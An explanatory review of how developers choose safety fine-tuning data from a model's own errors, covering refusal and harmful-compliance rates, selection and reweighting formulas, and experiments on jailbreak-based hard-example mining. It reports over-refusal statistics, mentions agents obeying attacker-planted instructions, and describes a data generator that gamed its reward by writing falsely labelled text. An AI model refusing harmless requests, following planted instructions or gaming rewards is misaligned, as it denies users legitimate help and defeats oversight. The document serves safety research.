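# Choosing safety training data by a model's own errors: methods, feedback risks and comparison with uniform mixing

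## How a model's errors can decide its next training batch

A developer builds a language model in two broad stages. In the first and longer stage the model learns to predict text. In the second, fine-tuning, it learns to answer requests in the way the developer wants. Safety fine-tuning is the part of the second stage that deals with harmful requests: which ones the model should decline, and which ones only sound dangerous and deserve an answer. In the simplest version the developer assembles pairs of a prompt and a training target, meaning the response that the model should learn to give, and adjusts the model until the targets become likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard objective:

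$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad \mathcal{D} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{general}} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th piece of the target, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that piece. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}$ holds ordinary instructions with answers, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$ holds harmful prompts with refusals. The formula doesn't specify how large each part should be. The paper cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, which reported that when refusals make up about 5% of the data, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The remaining failures are harder to remove and are of two kinds.

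Harmful compliance occurs when the model helps with a request that it should have refused or answered safely. Over-refusal occurs when it refuses a harmless one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the two rates over different sets of prompts:

$$\text{HCR} = P(\text{unsafe response} \mid \text{toxic prompt}), \qquad \text{ORR} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign prompt})$$

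They measured how often 21 openly available models refused benign prompts and how often they answered toxic ones unsafely. On OR-Bench, a test set of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and answered 0.30% of toxic ones unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of benign prompts but answered 29.71% of toxic ones unsafely. Airavata-7B had high rates of both errors (40.70% and 11.70%), while Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.80% and 0.16%).

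Across the 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.032. With so few models, a moderate relation is still possible, and *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Microsoft, 2024) found that models that refused more harmful prompts often refused more harmless ones too. In the same comparison, however, Llama-3 8B refused more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-mini (81.5% against 75.0%) but far fewer safe ones (2.4% against 23.2%). A developer has to measure both rates because one can't be inferred from the other. The direction of error is whichever failure is currently more common, in the model as a whole or in one category of request. Rates can differ considerably between categories. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts that mention Jewish people, about twice its overall rate.

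Language models now write much of the data for correcting either failure. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training*, call such synthetic data indispensable to language-model training in general. Recent safety work suggests one reason, which is that training can use matched pairs of prompts that real users seldom supply. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a generator moves from a topic to a subtopic to a specific harmful intent, then writes a request in the voice of a particular persona. It turns each harmful prompt into two similar ones, a harmful paraphrase to refuse and a look-alike benign prompt to answer, meaning a harmless request worded or framed like a harmful one. Models also write the answers used as training targets. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has two versions of every fine-tuning set, one with answers from the target model and one with answers from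 Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model. Because developers can request examples by type, they can also decide what the next batch should contain.

### One round, step by step

Error-directed selection means choosing, weighting or generating training examples according to where the current model fails. A round is one pass of measuring errors, building data, training and measuring again.

The round starts with rollouts, each of which is one response or sequence of actions sampled from a model on a given prompt. Because sampling involves chance, a model may refuse a prompt on one try and give harmful help on the next. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) drew 64 rollouts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which present a harmful request as role-play or a hypothetical to get past the model's training.

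A judge, which is a model or classifier, then labels each rollout as harmful, safe or a refusal. Gupta and colleagues let three classifiers vote and computed a harmful rate for every prompt $p$ from its $m$ rollouts:

$$hr(p) = \frac{\text{number of rollouts that at least two judges label harmful}}{m}$$

Of the 5,000 prompts, 2,607 never produced a harmful rollout, 5 always did, and 2,388 fell in between.

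The error rates are averages over prompts. When the harmful prompts are attacks, researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts on which the model gives a harmful answer. Over-refusal must be tested separately, on harmless prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses one classifier for both tests and counts refusals on harmful prompts and non-refusals on harmless ones as correct.

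Next, the developer divides the batch among categories of examples, and the right division differs from model to model. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compares mixtures of benign examples and refusals across several models. Trained on 95% benign examples and 5% refusals, ALLaM refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 17.7% of benign ones. With the same split, Fanar refused 79.0% of harmful prompts and 8.6% of benign ones, and it needed more refusal examples. The runs did not all have equal training exposure, so the gap is not a clean estimate of how the two models differ, but it is still a reason to measure a model's refusal rates before choosing its mixture.

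A prompt on which the model failed shows where it needs training, but the failed answer should not be the training target, because a model that learned to imitate it would fail more often. Gupta and colleagues therefore paired each in-between prompt with one of the model's own non-harmful rollouts, picked at random. The five prompts that always produced harmful rollouts had no such target and were excluded, so the method provides no training on the prompts where the model does worst, though there were few of them in this sample.

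Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, create new training targets by having a model repair its own failures. They work with agents, which are models that call tools over many steps. They collect failures from too much compliance, such as obeying an instruction planted by an attacker, and from too much caution, such as refusing a legitimate task. They give the model its failed attempt along with feedback, and it generates several corrected versions. Each version is scored by verifiers, which are checks that decide whether a response may enter training. A verifier can be a judge, a rule, or a test of the environment's state. For tasks that can run, Yin and colleagues reset the environment, execute the repair and check the result. The filter rejects any repair that is secure only because it refuses a legitimate task.

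A failed answer has one legitimate use in training, as input. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that shows the model its own response and trains it to produce an expert's critique and verdict on that response. This teaches the model to recognise the fault without training it to produce the faulty answer.

After training, the developer measures both errors again and decides whether to keep the new model. In Zheng and colleagues' loop, automated red-teaming (deliberately attacking the current model to find failures) provides successful attacks as raw material for training data. Small trials narrow down the training recipes, and the best ones get full training. The version with the largest fall in ASR becomes the next target, provided it still follows instructions and its over-refusal stays within a limit relative to the original model. If no version passes, the loop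 stops. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which uses the same loop, explains that fresh attacks are collected every time because an earlier update may have introduced weaknesses. Responses gathered this way are on-policy data, meaning they are sampled from the current state of the model being trained.

The idea predates such automation. In its 2024 "break-fix" cycle, Microsoft curated safety data, trained models on it, ran benchmarks, had an independent red team test candidate models, and built more data around the team's findings. Several rounds cut harmful content on the red team's prompts by 75% on average. This figure compares the finished models with versions that lacked the safety training, so it does not isolate the effect of the red team's findings. More rounds do not always help, because models trained on the output of earlier ones can lose diversity and accuracy, a problem known as model collapse.

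### Four levers

A developer who knows the model's error rates can use them to select, resample, reweight or generate training examples. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) classify and formalise the first three methods in *DataFlex*, a framework for adjusting data during training. Suppose there are $N$ examples in $K$ categories $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_K$.

Selection keeps a subset $\mathcal{S}$ of the data, no larger than a budget $B$, and drops the rest. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a simple case in which the developers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and discarded the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded a response for doing better than others to the same prompt, so the discarded prompts would have provided no training signal. *DataRx* (2026) rates an example by the gap between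 a reference safe answer and the model's current response to the same prompt.

Resampling changes how often training draws on each category. The developer sets mixture weights

$$w_k \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

where $w_k$ is the probability that the next example comes from category $k$. Some methods move these weights during a single training run, for instance by excess loss, the model's loss on an example minus the loss that a reference model reaches on it.

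Reweighting keeps every example and changes how strongly each one moves the model. With $\ell$ for the loss on one example, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reweight}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0.$$

Setting every $\lambda_i$ to $1/N$ gives ordinary training. Liang and colleagues point out that selection and resampling are special cases of reweighting. Weights of 0 and 1 amount to selection, and $\lambda_i = w_k/|\mathcal{D}_k|$ for every example in category $k$ amounts to resampling. In practice, though, selection and resampling can save computation because they act before the model processes an example, whereas reweighting has to process each example at least as far as its loss.

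Generation creates new examples, such as an attack or a repaired answer. It falls outside the *DataFlex* scheme, which starts from a given corpus. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, include it by letting the pool of candidates change as the model does. Their survey treats all of these methods as policies for allocating a training budget and shows why one may not replace another. For example, category weights cannot single out one difficult prompt within a category, while plain selection cannot weight retained examples differently by category.

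The survey also sorts post-training methods by what information they use from the model. Data-only methods use none, frozen-state methods use information from one fixed version, and evolving-state methods use information from the model as it changes. Gupta and colleagues' mining is frozen-state under this scheme, since they score the prompts once, before training. Zheng and colleagues' loop is evolving-state, since it uses new attacks in each round.

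### A batch of 1,000

Suppose that a model shows harmful compliance on 12% of harmful prompts and over-refusal on 4% of look-alike benign prompts. The next batch has room for 1,000 examples: harmful prompts with safe targets, and look-alike benign prompts with helpful ones. Write $e_k$ for the error rate in category $k$. A simple rule sets the shares in proportion to error and blends in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of equal shares:

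$$w_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e_k}{\sum_j e_j} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

| Rule | Harmful prompts | Look-alike benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 500 | 500 |
| Proportional to error ($\varepsilon = 0$) | 750 | 250 |
| Proportional, blended with 20% equal shares ($\varepsilon = 0.2$) | 700 | 300 |

The middle row comes from 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75. In the last row, 800 places are divided in proportion to the errors, giving 600 and 200, and the other 200 are split evenly.

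The developer can reach the 750/250 balance by resampling or reweighting. Resampling draws 750 harmful prompts and 250 benign ones. Reweighting keeps a 500/500 batch but gives each harmful example a weight of 0.0015 and each benign one 0.0005, so the totals are 0.75 and 0.25. Both methods give harmful prompts the same emphasis, but the resampled batch can include 250 harmful prompts that the reweighted batch lacks. If the pool has only 400 suitable harmful prompts, the developer has to generate the other 350 for the resampled batch.

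The proportional rule depends only on the ratio of the error rates, not their size. Rates of 1.2% and 0.4% would produce the same 750 and 250, although at that level a few mistakes by the judge could reverse the ratio. The rule also gives a needless refusal the same weight as a harmful answer. Its most basic assumption is that more examples of a kind will reduce the matching error. Xu and colleagues warn that this may not hold, because a gap in coverage shows where a model is weak but not whether the available examples will close the gap. The rule also does not prevent overshooting. If the next measurement found 3% harmful compliance and 9% over-refusal, the proportional shares would change to 250 and 750. The blend would instead give 300 and 700, and it guarantees each category at least 100 examples even when its measured error is zero.

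In a working system, Zheng and colleagues determine by experiment how much training data to draw from each of three sources: examples built from current attacks, examples replayed from earlier safety training, and general tasks that protect the model's other abilities.

### Two meanings of "uniform"

The natural baseline for any such scheme is uniform mixing, a term with two meanings. Equal-share mixing, the main sense, gives each category the same share of examples throughout training, so $w_k = 1/K$. Size-proportional mixing draws uniformly from all datasets pooled together, so $w_k = |\mathcal{D}_k|/N$ and the largest dataset supplies the most examples. With 9,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 look-alike benign prompts available, equal-share mixing fills the batch of 1,000 with 500 of each, while size-proportional mixing fills it with 900 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

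Liang and colleagues use both senses of uniform mixing in their experiments. One method for tuning category weights starts with equal shares for seven text sources, and a random baseline in another experiment samples individual examples uniformly. The difference is large for the seven sources, since web pages from CommonCrawl make up 54.1% of the collection and StackExchange 2.8%, while equal shares would give each 14.3%. A result that "beats uniform mixing" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

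Even equal shares depend on how the developer defines the categories. The default set in *Safety Mid-Training* has 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general ones, but the individual datasets within it contribute unequally. One safety dataset supplies 33% of the prompts, while a set of mathematics problems supplies 6%.

### No settled name, and three positions

Xu and colleagues observe that research on data strategy goes by separate names, including selection, pruning, reweighting, mixture optimisation and curricula. In the safety literature, Gupta and colleagues speak of hard-example mining, Zheng and colleagues of recursive safety improvement, and Yin and colleagues of self-evolution. The practice these have in common has no settled name, and "error-directed selection" is a descriptive label for it.

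Researchers and developers can take three positions on using a model's errors to choose its next training batch. Supporters of error-directed selection would spend the training budget where the current model fails, arguing that it learns little from examples it already handles. Supporters of a fixed mixture argue that keeping the same broad mix of data in every round protects behaviour that the latest measurement of errors did not test. Others consider errors a good guide to where a model needs data, but would not train on anything built from them until a verifier has confirmed the corrected answer.

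## The case for training on the prompts a model fails

Supporters of error-directed selection argue that a training example changes a model only to the extent that the model's current output differs from the target. If a model already refuses a harmful prompt 98 times in 100, training on another refusal changes it very little, yet that example takes up as much of the batch as a prompt for which the model gives harmful help half the time.

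### How much one prompt can teach

A simplified case makes the argument exact. Suppose that a model faces a harmful prompt and makes a single choice, to refuse or to comply. One number, the logit $z$, sets the probability of refusal, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the probability of failure is $p = 1 - \sigma(z)$. In supervised fine-tuning the target is a refusal, and the loss and its gradient are

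$$\ell(z) = -\log \sigma(z) = -\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dz} = -(1-\sigma(z)) = -p.$$

The gradient determines how far a training step moves the logit, and its size is $p$. The gradient for a prompt with $p = 0.5$ is therefore 25 times as large as for one with $p = 0.02$, so 40 prompts at $p = 0.5$ contribute the same total gradient as 1,000 at $p = 0.02$. The algebra is the same for a benign prompt that resembles a harmful one, except that the target is a helpful answer and $p$ is the probability of a refusal.

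Reinforcement learning provides no target. The model samples an answer and receives a reward, here 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The expected reward is $J = \sigma(z) = 1-p$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z)) = p(1-p).$$

If a model fails a prompt with probability $p$, the reinforcement learning signal is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0196 at $p = 0.02$ and 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, a ratio of about 13. Supervised and reinforcement learning differ most on prompts that the model nearly always fails. At $p = 0.98$, the supervised gradient is close to its maximum because the model would rarely produce the target answer. The reinforcement signal is only 0.0196 because the model rarely samples a refusal that could earn a reward.

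Several analyses from 2026 reach the same result for models trained on problems with checkable answers. *Prompt replay* (2026) derives an upper bound on the improvement from one training step. The bound is proportional to the variance of the reward, which is $p(1-p)$ when the reward is either 0 or 1 and $p$ is the probability of a 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same factor and adds that a verifier's mistakes weaken the signal, which disappears when the verifier's false positive and false negative rates sum to 1.

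The widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) complicates this a little. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the division changes the dependence from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which favours $p = 0.5$ over $p = 0.02$ by less than four to one. But a group whose answers all earn the same reward gives no signal, and such groups are common when $p$ is near 0 or 1. For groups of eight answers, *ThinkPrior* (2026) puts the chance of getting both right and wrong answers at 99.2% for $p = 0.5$ and 33.7% for $p = 0.05$. The same formula, $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, gives about 15% for $p = 0.02$.

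| Failure probability $p$ | Supervised gradient | Reinforcement signal | With GRPO's division | Chance of a mixed group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 15% |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a formula for the training signal when rewards are 0 or 1. If $k$ of the $G$ answers sampled for a prompt are correct, the step on that prompt scales with $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With eight answers, this value is 0.5 if four are correct, 0.33 if one is correct, and zero if none are.

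These calculations treat each prompt in isolation. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a strong push toward refusal on one prompt can also change its responses to prompts it should answer. The supervised formula also treats every target as correct, so a mislabelled example can produce as large a gradient as a difficult one. Finally, the size of a gradient indicates how much the model will change, not how much it will improve on new prompts.

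### Earlier uses of the idea

Concentrating training on mistakes is an old idea in machine learning. Boosting, which dates from around 1990, trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their votes. In AdaBoost, its best-known form, each new classifier gives extra weight to the examples its predecessors got wrong. Hard-example mining does the same within a single model. Gupta and colleagues trace their method to 2016 work on object detection by Shrivastava and colleagues, who concentrated updates on images that the detector currently misclassified.

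Search models are trained using negatives, which are pairs of a query and an irrelevant document. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, reports that random negatives are mostly too easy and give a weak training signal, so researchers mine for harder ones. Mining often turns up relevant documents that nobody labelled as relevant, and much later research tries to detect or avoid these false negatives.

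Mining can also add nothing. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) trains a model to find targets in sonar images, then fine-tunes it on all known targets plus the 5,000 background images that it rates as most target-like. An otherwise identical control uses 5,000 random background images. Across three seeds (repeat runs with different random starting points), the mined version scored 0.0045 lower on the main measure, which is within the margin of error of 0.0119. This is probably because the model had already fitted the images available for mining almost perfectly, so the hardest of them did not resemble the images it would fail on in a new location. Any benefit came from rebalancing the classes, which random selection did equally well. An experiment therefore needs a random selection of the same size as a control to show that errors are a useful guide.

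### Self-mined hardness

Gupta and colleagues ran such a control for safety training in their May 2026 study. They scored prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, by harmful rate, using 64 rollouts and three judges as before. The eligible pool excluded prompts whose rollouts were never harmful or always harmful. It held 2,388 prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

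The gradient argument supports excluding prompts that the model always passes, but not prompts that it always fails, since these would have the largest supervised gradients. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could write the safe targets that the failed prompts lack. Another option is to repair the failed answer, as Yin, Li and Wang do for agents.

Most eligible prompts were only slightly difficult. On the 8B model, 31% had a harmful rate below 5%, while 4.8% had a rate of 80% or more. Gupta and colleagues sorted the pool from hardest to easiest and compared five training sets, or arms, on each model:

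- the hardest half of the pool;
- a random half of the same pool;
- the hardest half, alternating one for one with look-alike benign prompts;
- the random half, alternating with the same look-alike benign prompts;
- a control made up only of ordinary benign prompts.

Each harmful prompt had the same target in every arm that used it, so differences in target wording cannot explain the results. For the benign examples, the researchers sampled four rollouts per prompt, kept prompts with at least one non-refusal, and used one such answer as the target. The table gives the ASR and the refusal rate on look-alike benign prompts, both measured on WildJailbreak's test set.

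| Training data | ASR, 8B | Refusal of look-alikes, 8B | ASR, 3B | Refusal of look-alikes, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary benign prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

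When the training data included no benign prompts that resembled jailbreaks, training on the hardest half gave similar results to training on a random half. Both nearly eliminated harmful answers, but both left the models refusing most such benign prompts. The 8B model's refusals of ordinary benign prompts also rose, from 4.5% to 32.0% with the hardest half and 35.7% with the random half.

The choice between the hardest half and a random half mattered once the mixture included look-alike benign prompts. On the 8B model, training on the hardest half gave a lower ASR than training on the random half (5.1% against 7.9%) but more refusals of look-alikes (49.0% against 30.0%). Given 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 look-alikes, choosing the hardest half would prevent 28 harmful answers and cause 190 additional refusals. On the 3B model, the figures would be 34 and 138. Training on the hardest half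 also led to more refusals of look-alikes on a second test set, WildGuardMix, with rates of 51.2% against 39.8% on the 8B model and 72.5% against 54.5% on the 3B model. Gupta and colleagues conclude that prioritizing the hardest prompts shifts the balance toward safety but is not strictly better.

A developer could also move the balance without measuring difficulty, by using random harmful prompts and fewer benign ones. No arm tested this directly, but the two random arms allow a rough estimate. On the 8B model, they gave an ASR of 3.1% with 78.6% refusals and an ASR of 7.9% with 30.0% refusals. A straight line between these results reaches an ASR of 5.1% at about 58% refusals, while the hardest-half mixture reached it at 49.0%. On the 3B model, the same method gives about 75% refusals, while the hardest-half mixture had 66.2%. This suggests that difficulty carried some useful information.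 The estimate probably favours the hardest half, though, because trade-off curves of this kind usually bend below a straight line, which would reduce or remove its advantage.

Gupta and colleagues also ranked only the harmful prompts by difficulty. Based on the midpoints of their published bands, the average harmful rate on the 8B model was roughly 38% in the hardest half and 21% in the whole pool. The model refused the look-alike benign prompts 17.5% of the time on average, before a filter removed those it refused in all four attempts. By the supervised formula, the hardest-half mixture therefore began with at least twice as much push toward refusal as toward helpful answers, even though it contained equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. That may account for some of the additional refusals. An arm that also chose the benign prompts by how often the model refused them would test this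 and be closer to what supporters of error-directed selection propose.

The benign-only control, which trained on harmless prompts with the model's own answers, weakened refusals that had worked before. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, its ASR rose from 1.1% to 6.8% on the 8B model and from 8.0% to 10.6% on the 3B model. In longer runs that matched the mixed arms, it reached 8.1% and 16.6%. Yet the same control reduced the 3B model's ASR on WildJailbreak from 20.1% to 11.8%. If training without harmful prompts can shift the ASR by eight points, the gap of about three points between the mixed arms needs to be replicated. The gap appeared on both models, which supports it, but the paper lists only one training seed and gives no margins of error.

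The design limits the conclusions in other ways. The experiment covers a single round, so it doesn't test what would happen if the developer measured the new over-refusal and corrected for it. Both models belong to the Llama 3 family. The researchers chose the half-pool cutoff after inspecting the distribution of difficulty, although they argue that its shape justifies the choice. The hardest-half arms also used prompts in descending order of difficulty, while the random arms used random order, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of ordering.

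The random half is also drawn from the eligible pool rather than from all harmful prompts, so the model had failed on every prompt in it at least once. On average, half of its prompts are also in the hardest half. The experiment therefore compares two degrees of selection by the model's errors, and does not test whether the model would have learned less from prompts it never failed.

### Selecting by a gap between reasoning and answer

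Counting failures takes many rollouts, and the count does not show why the model failed. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different signal in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a refusal from the model's internal activations. In several models with weak safety training, this probability rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The models complied even though their activations had indicated refusal for most of the reasoning.

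The researchers traced much of the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. When they disabled 3% of the heads, the attack success rate fell below 10%. This supports their view that such models already have the ability to refuse and need only a little training to restore it.

Their selection method, Cliff-as-a-judge, gives each training prompt $x$ a misalignment score,

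$$\text{MS}(x) = I(x) - I'(x),$$

where $I$ is the highest refusal score during the reasoning and $I'$ is the score at the end. The method keeps the prompts with the largest gaps. Unlike the harmful rate, this score passes over a harmful prompt that the model never registers as harmful, since $I$ is low from the start. It finds failures that look easy to repair, which may not be the most serious ones.

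Yin, Leong and colleagues applied the method to about 40,000 training examples from WildJailbreak and fine-tuned two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the top 700. They compared the results with those from training on the full set and on unsafe cases selected by keyword rules or a judge model. The table shows the ASR on direct harmful requests (JailbreakBench) and jailbreaks (WildJailbreak).

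| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Judge model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest gaps | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The method achieved most of the reduction in ASR with less than 2% of the data, though ASR was still 2 to 5 percentage points higher than after training on the full set. It also did less damage to other abilities. The 7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 45.4% to 42.9% after training on the full set and to 44.7% after training on the 700 examples.

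This is good evidence that a small set can suffice, but weaker evidence that the gap is the right way to choose it, because the benchmark comparison has no arm with 700 random examples. Small random sets can also be effective. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which adds safety examples to other fine-tuning data, 500 random examples reduced the ASR from an estimated 58% to 8.7%, while 500 chosen by the behaviour they show, such as a refusal, reduced it to 7.8%. With 150 examples the difference was larger, at 27.4% for random examples and 20.4% for chosen ones. This method improved on random selection without measuring the model's errors, so an error-based method that also beats random selection does not show that errors are the best guide.

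The benchmark comparison also leaves out over-refusal. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the arms with the lowest ASR refused around 80% or more of the benign prompts that resembled harmful ones, so a 5% ASR alone cannot show whether a model has learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Generating new examples around failures

Selection can only use prompts that already exist. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (Song, Razdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, PaDA-Agent, that generates new ones from patterns in a small model's errors. The system tests the fine-tuned model on questions held back from training (a validation set) and samples 50 of the errors. A larger language model proposes a cause for each error, and the system groups similar causes into clusters. For each cluster, the larger model describes the weakness and writes a strategy for producing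 examples that address it.

The system then applies these strategies to existing training examples and generates more examples from the model's mistakes on its training set. Another model scores the results from 1 to 10 and returns any batch that scores below 7, up to three times. The system adds accepted examples to the training data and can repeat the cycle. The validation questions are never used for training, which reduces the risk that the model memorises the test that guides the process.

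Song and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B with questions that have checkable answers. They compared it with AugGPT, a control that generates the same amount of synthetic data without using the model's errors, and with LLMs-as-Instructors, which uses only errors on the training set. With 1,000 original training examples, the test scores were as follows:

| Test | Original data only | AugGPT | LLMs-as-Instructors | PaDA-Agent |
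|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC Challenge) | 52.6% | 53.8% | 49.2% | 54.6% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Commonsense (HellaSwag) | 24.2% | 45.2% | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| Reading (SQuAD) | 60.4% | 59.4% | 63.2% | 63.6% |

The paper reports an average relative gain over the original data of 32.0% for PaDA-Agent and 20.4% for AugGPT. HellaSwag, where the score more than doubled, dominates both averages. Without it, PaDA-Agent gains about 5% on average and AugGPT loses about 2%. Across all the data sizes tested, PaDA-Agent beat AugGPT in 10 of 13 comparisons, but several of the differences could be due to chance on tests of about 500 questions.

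The choice of which errors to learn from also seems to matter. With 1,000 examples, LLMs-as-Instructors scored lower than training on the original data alone in both science and mathematics. Errors on held-back questions may be more useful because they show where a model fails on material it has not already fitted, the same explanation as in the sonar experiment. Song and colleagues tested parts of their system by removing them one at a time. On HellaSwag, removing the validation patterns lowered the score by 3.8 points and removing the training errors lowered it by 2.7. On ARC Challenge, removing the training errors had the larger effect, lowering the score by 1.8 points compared with 0.3 for the validation patterns.

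Of the methods considered here, this one has the clearest advantage over an equal amount of data generated without regard to the model's errors. However, it was tested on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, not on safety training. Those questions have answer keys, and learning to answer one correctly seldom makes a model worse at others. Safety developers have to rely on judges, and they have to prevent gains on harmful prompts from causing losses on harmless ones.

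### Training a guardrail against its own mistakes

The closest safety counterpart comes from guardrail classifiers, separate models that label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. They can also err in two ways, by missing harmful text or by flagging harmless text. Developers can train a classifier against a generator that searches for inputs the classifier gets wrong.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, start with labelled safe and unsafe text. A generator rewrites each example in a chosen language with instructions to preserve the label, and the classifier labels the new version. Only misclassified rewrites join the training set:

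$$\mathcal{S}^{(t)} = \mathcal{S}^{(t-1)} \cup \{\tilde{x} : \hat{y}(\tilde{x}) \neq y\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}^{(t)}$ is the training set in round $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is a rewritten example, $y$ is the label of the original, and $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's prediction. The researchers retrain the classifier from scratch on the larger set in every round, so old examples stay in use. They also train the generator to prefer rewrites that fool the classifier over rewrites that it labels correctly. The two models thus play a game with the objective

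$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

in which the classifier $\theta$ reduces its loss, the generator $\phi$ raises it, and the last term penalises the generator for moving too far from its starting point. Deng and colleagues prove that, for a suitable $\beta$, the process converges to an equilibrium where neither side can gain by changing alone.

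Their 0.5-billion-parameter classifier outperformed guardrails of similar size by more than 20% on average across six benchmarks. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework for Chinese and ran three iterations. It also had the generator rate each rewrite's quality, so that the preferred examples would be well formed as well as difficult. Its 8-billion-parameter classifier scored 89.77 on the paper's own test set, a relative improvement of 15.92% over the next-best guardrail. These comparisons are between complete systems trained on different data, so they cannot isolate the effect of concentrating on misclassified examples.

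Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) report before-and-after results for one classifier in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They measured its loss on every training example and discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable labelling mistakes or outliers. From the rest they kept the examples with above-average loss, which they describe as "hard but learnable". They fine-tuned a generator on these, used it to write 10,000 new examples, and trained the classifier on them. Gupta and colleagues put the prompts with the highest harmful rates first instead of discarding them.

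The classifier improved on most measures, but its results were mixed on ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts. The F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms at a single cut-off, fell from 0.686 to 0.572. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs, rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The classifier became better at ranking prompts by risk, but its existing cut-off between safe and unsafe became less suitable. As with the language models, training on difficult cases shifted the balance between missed harm and false alarms. The experiment had no comparison with 10,000 examples generated without regard to difficulty, so it does not show how much the focus on hard cases contributed.

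Ilin and colleagues then rewarded the generator directly for text that gave the classifier a high loss. It soon learned to write unsafe text labelled as safe, and the reverse, because a false label guarantees a high loss. Deng and colleagues' proof assumes that rewriting preserves the label, which this generator failed to do. One stage of this training lowered the ToxicChat scores slightly, to 0.566 for F1 and 0.776 for the area under the curve. A second stage lowered them to 0.470 and 0.694.

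## Setting each category's share by its current error

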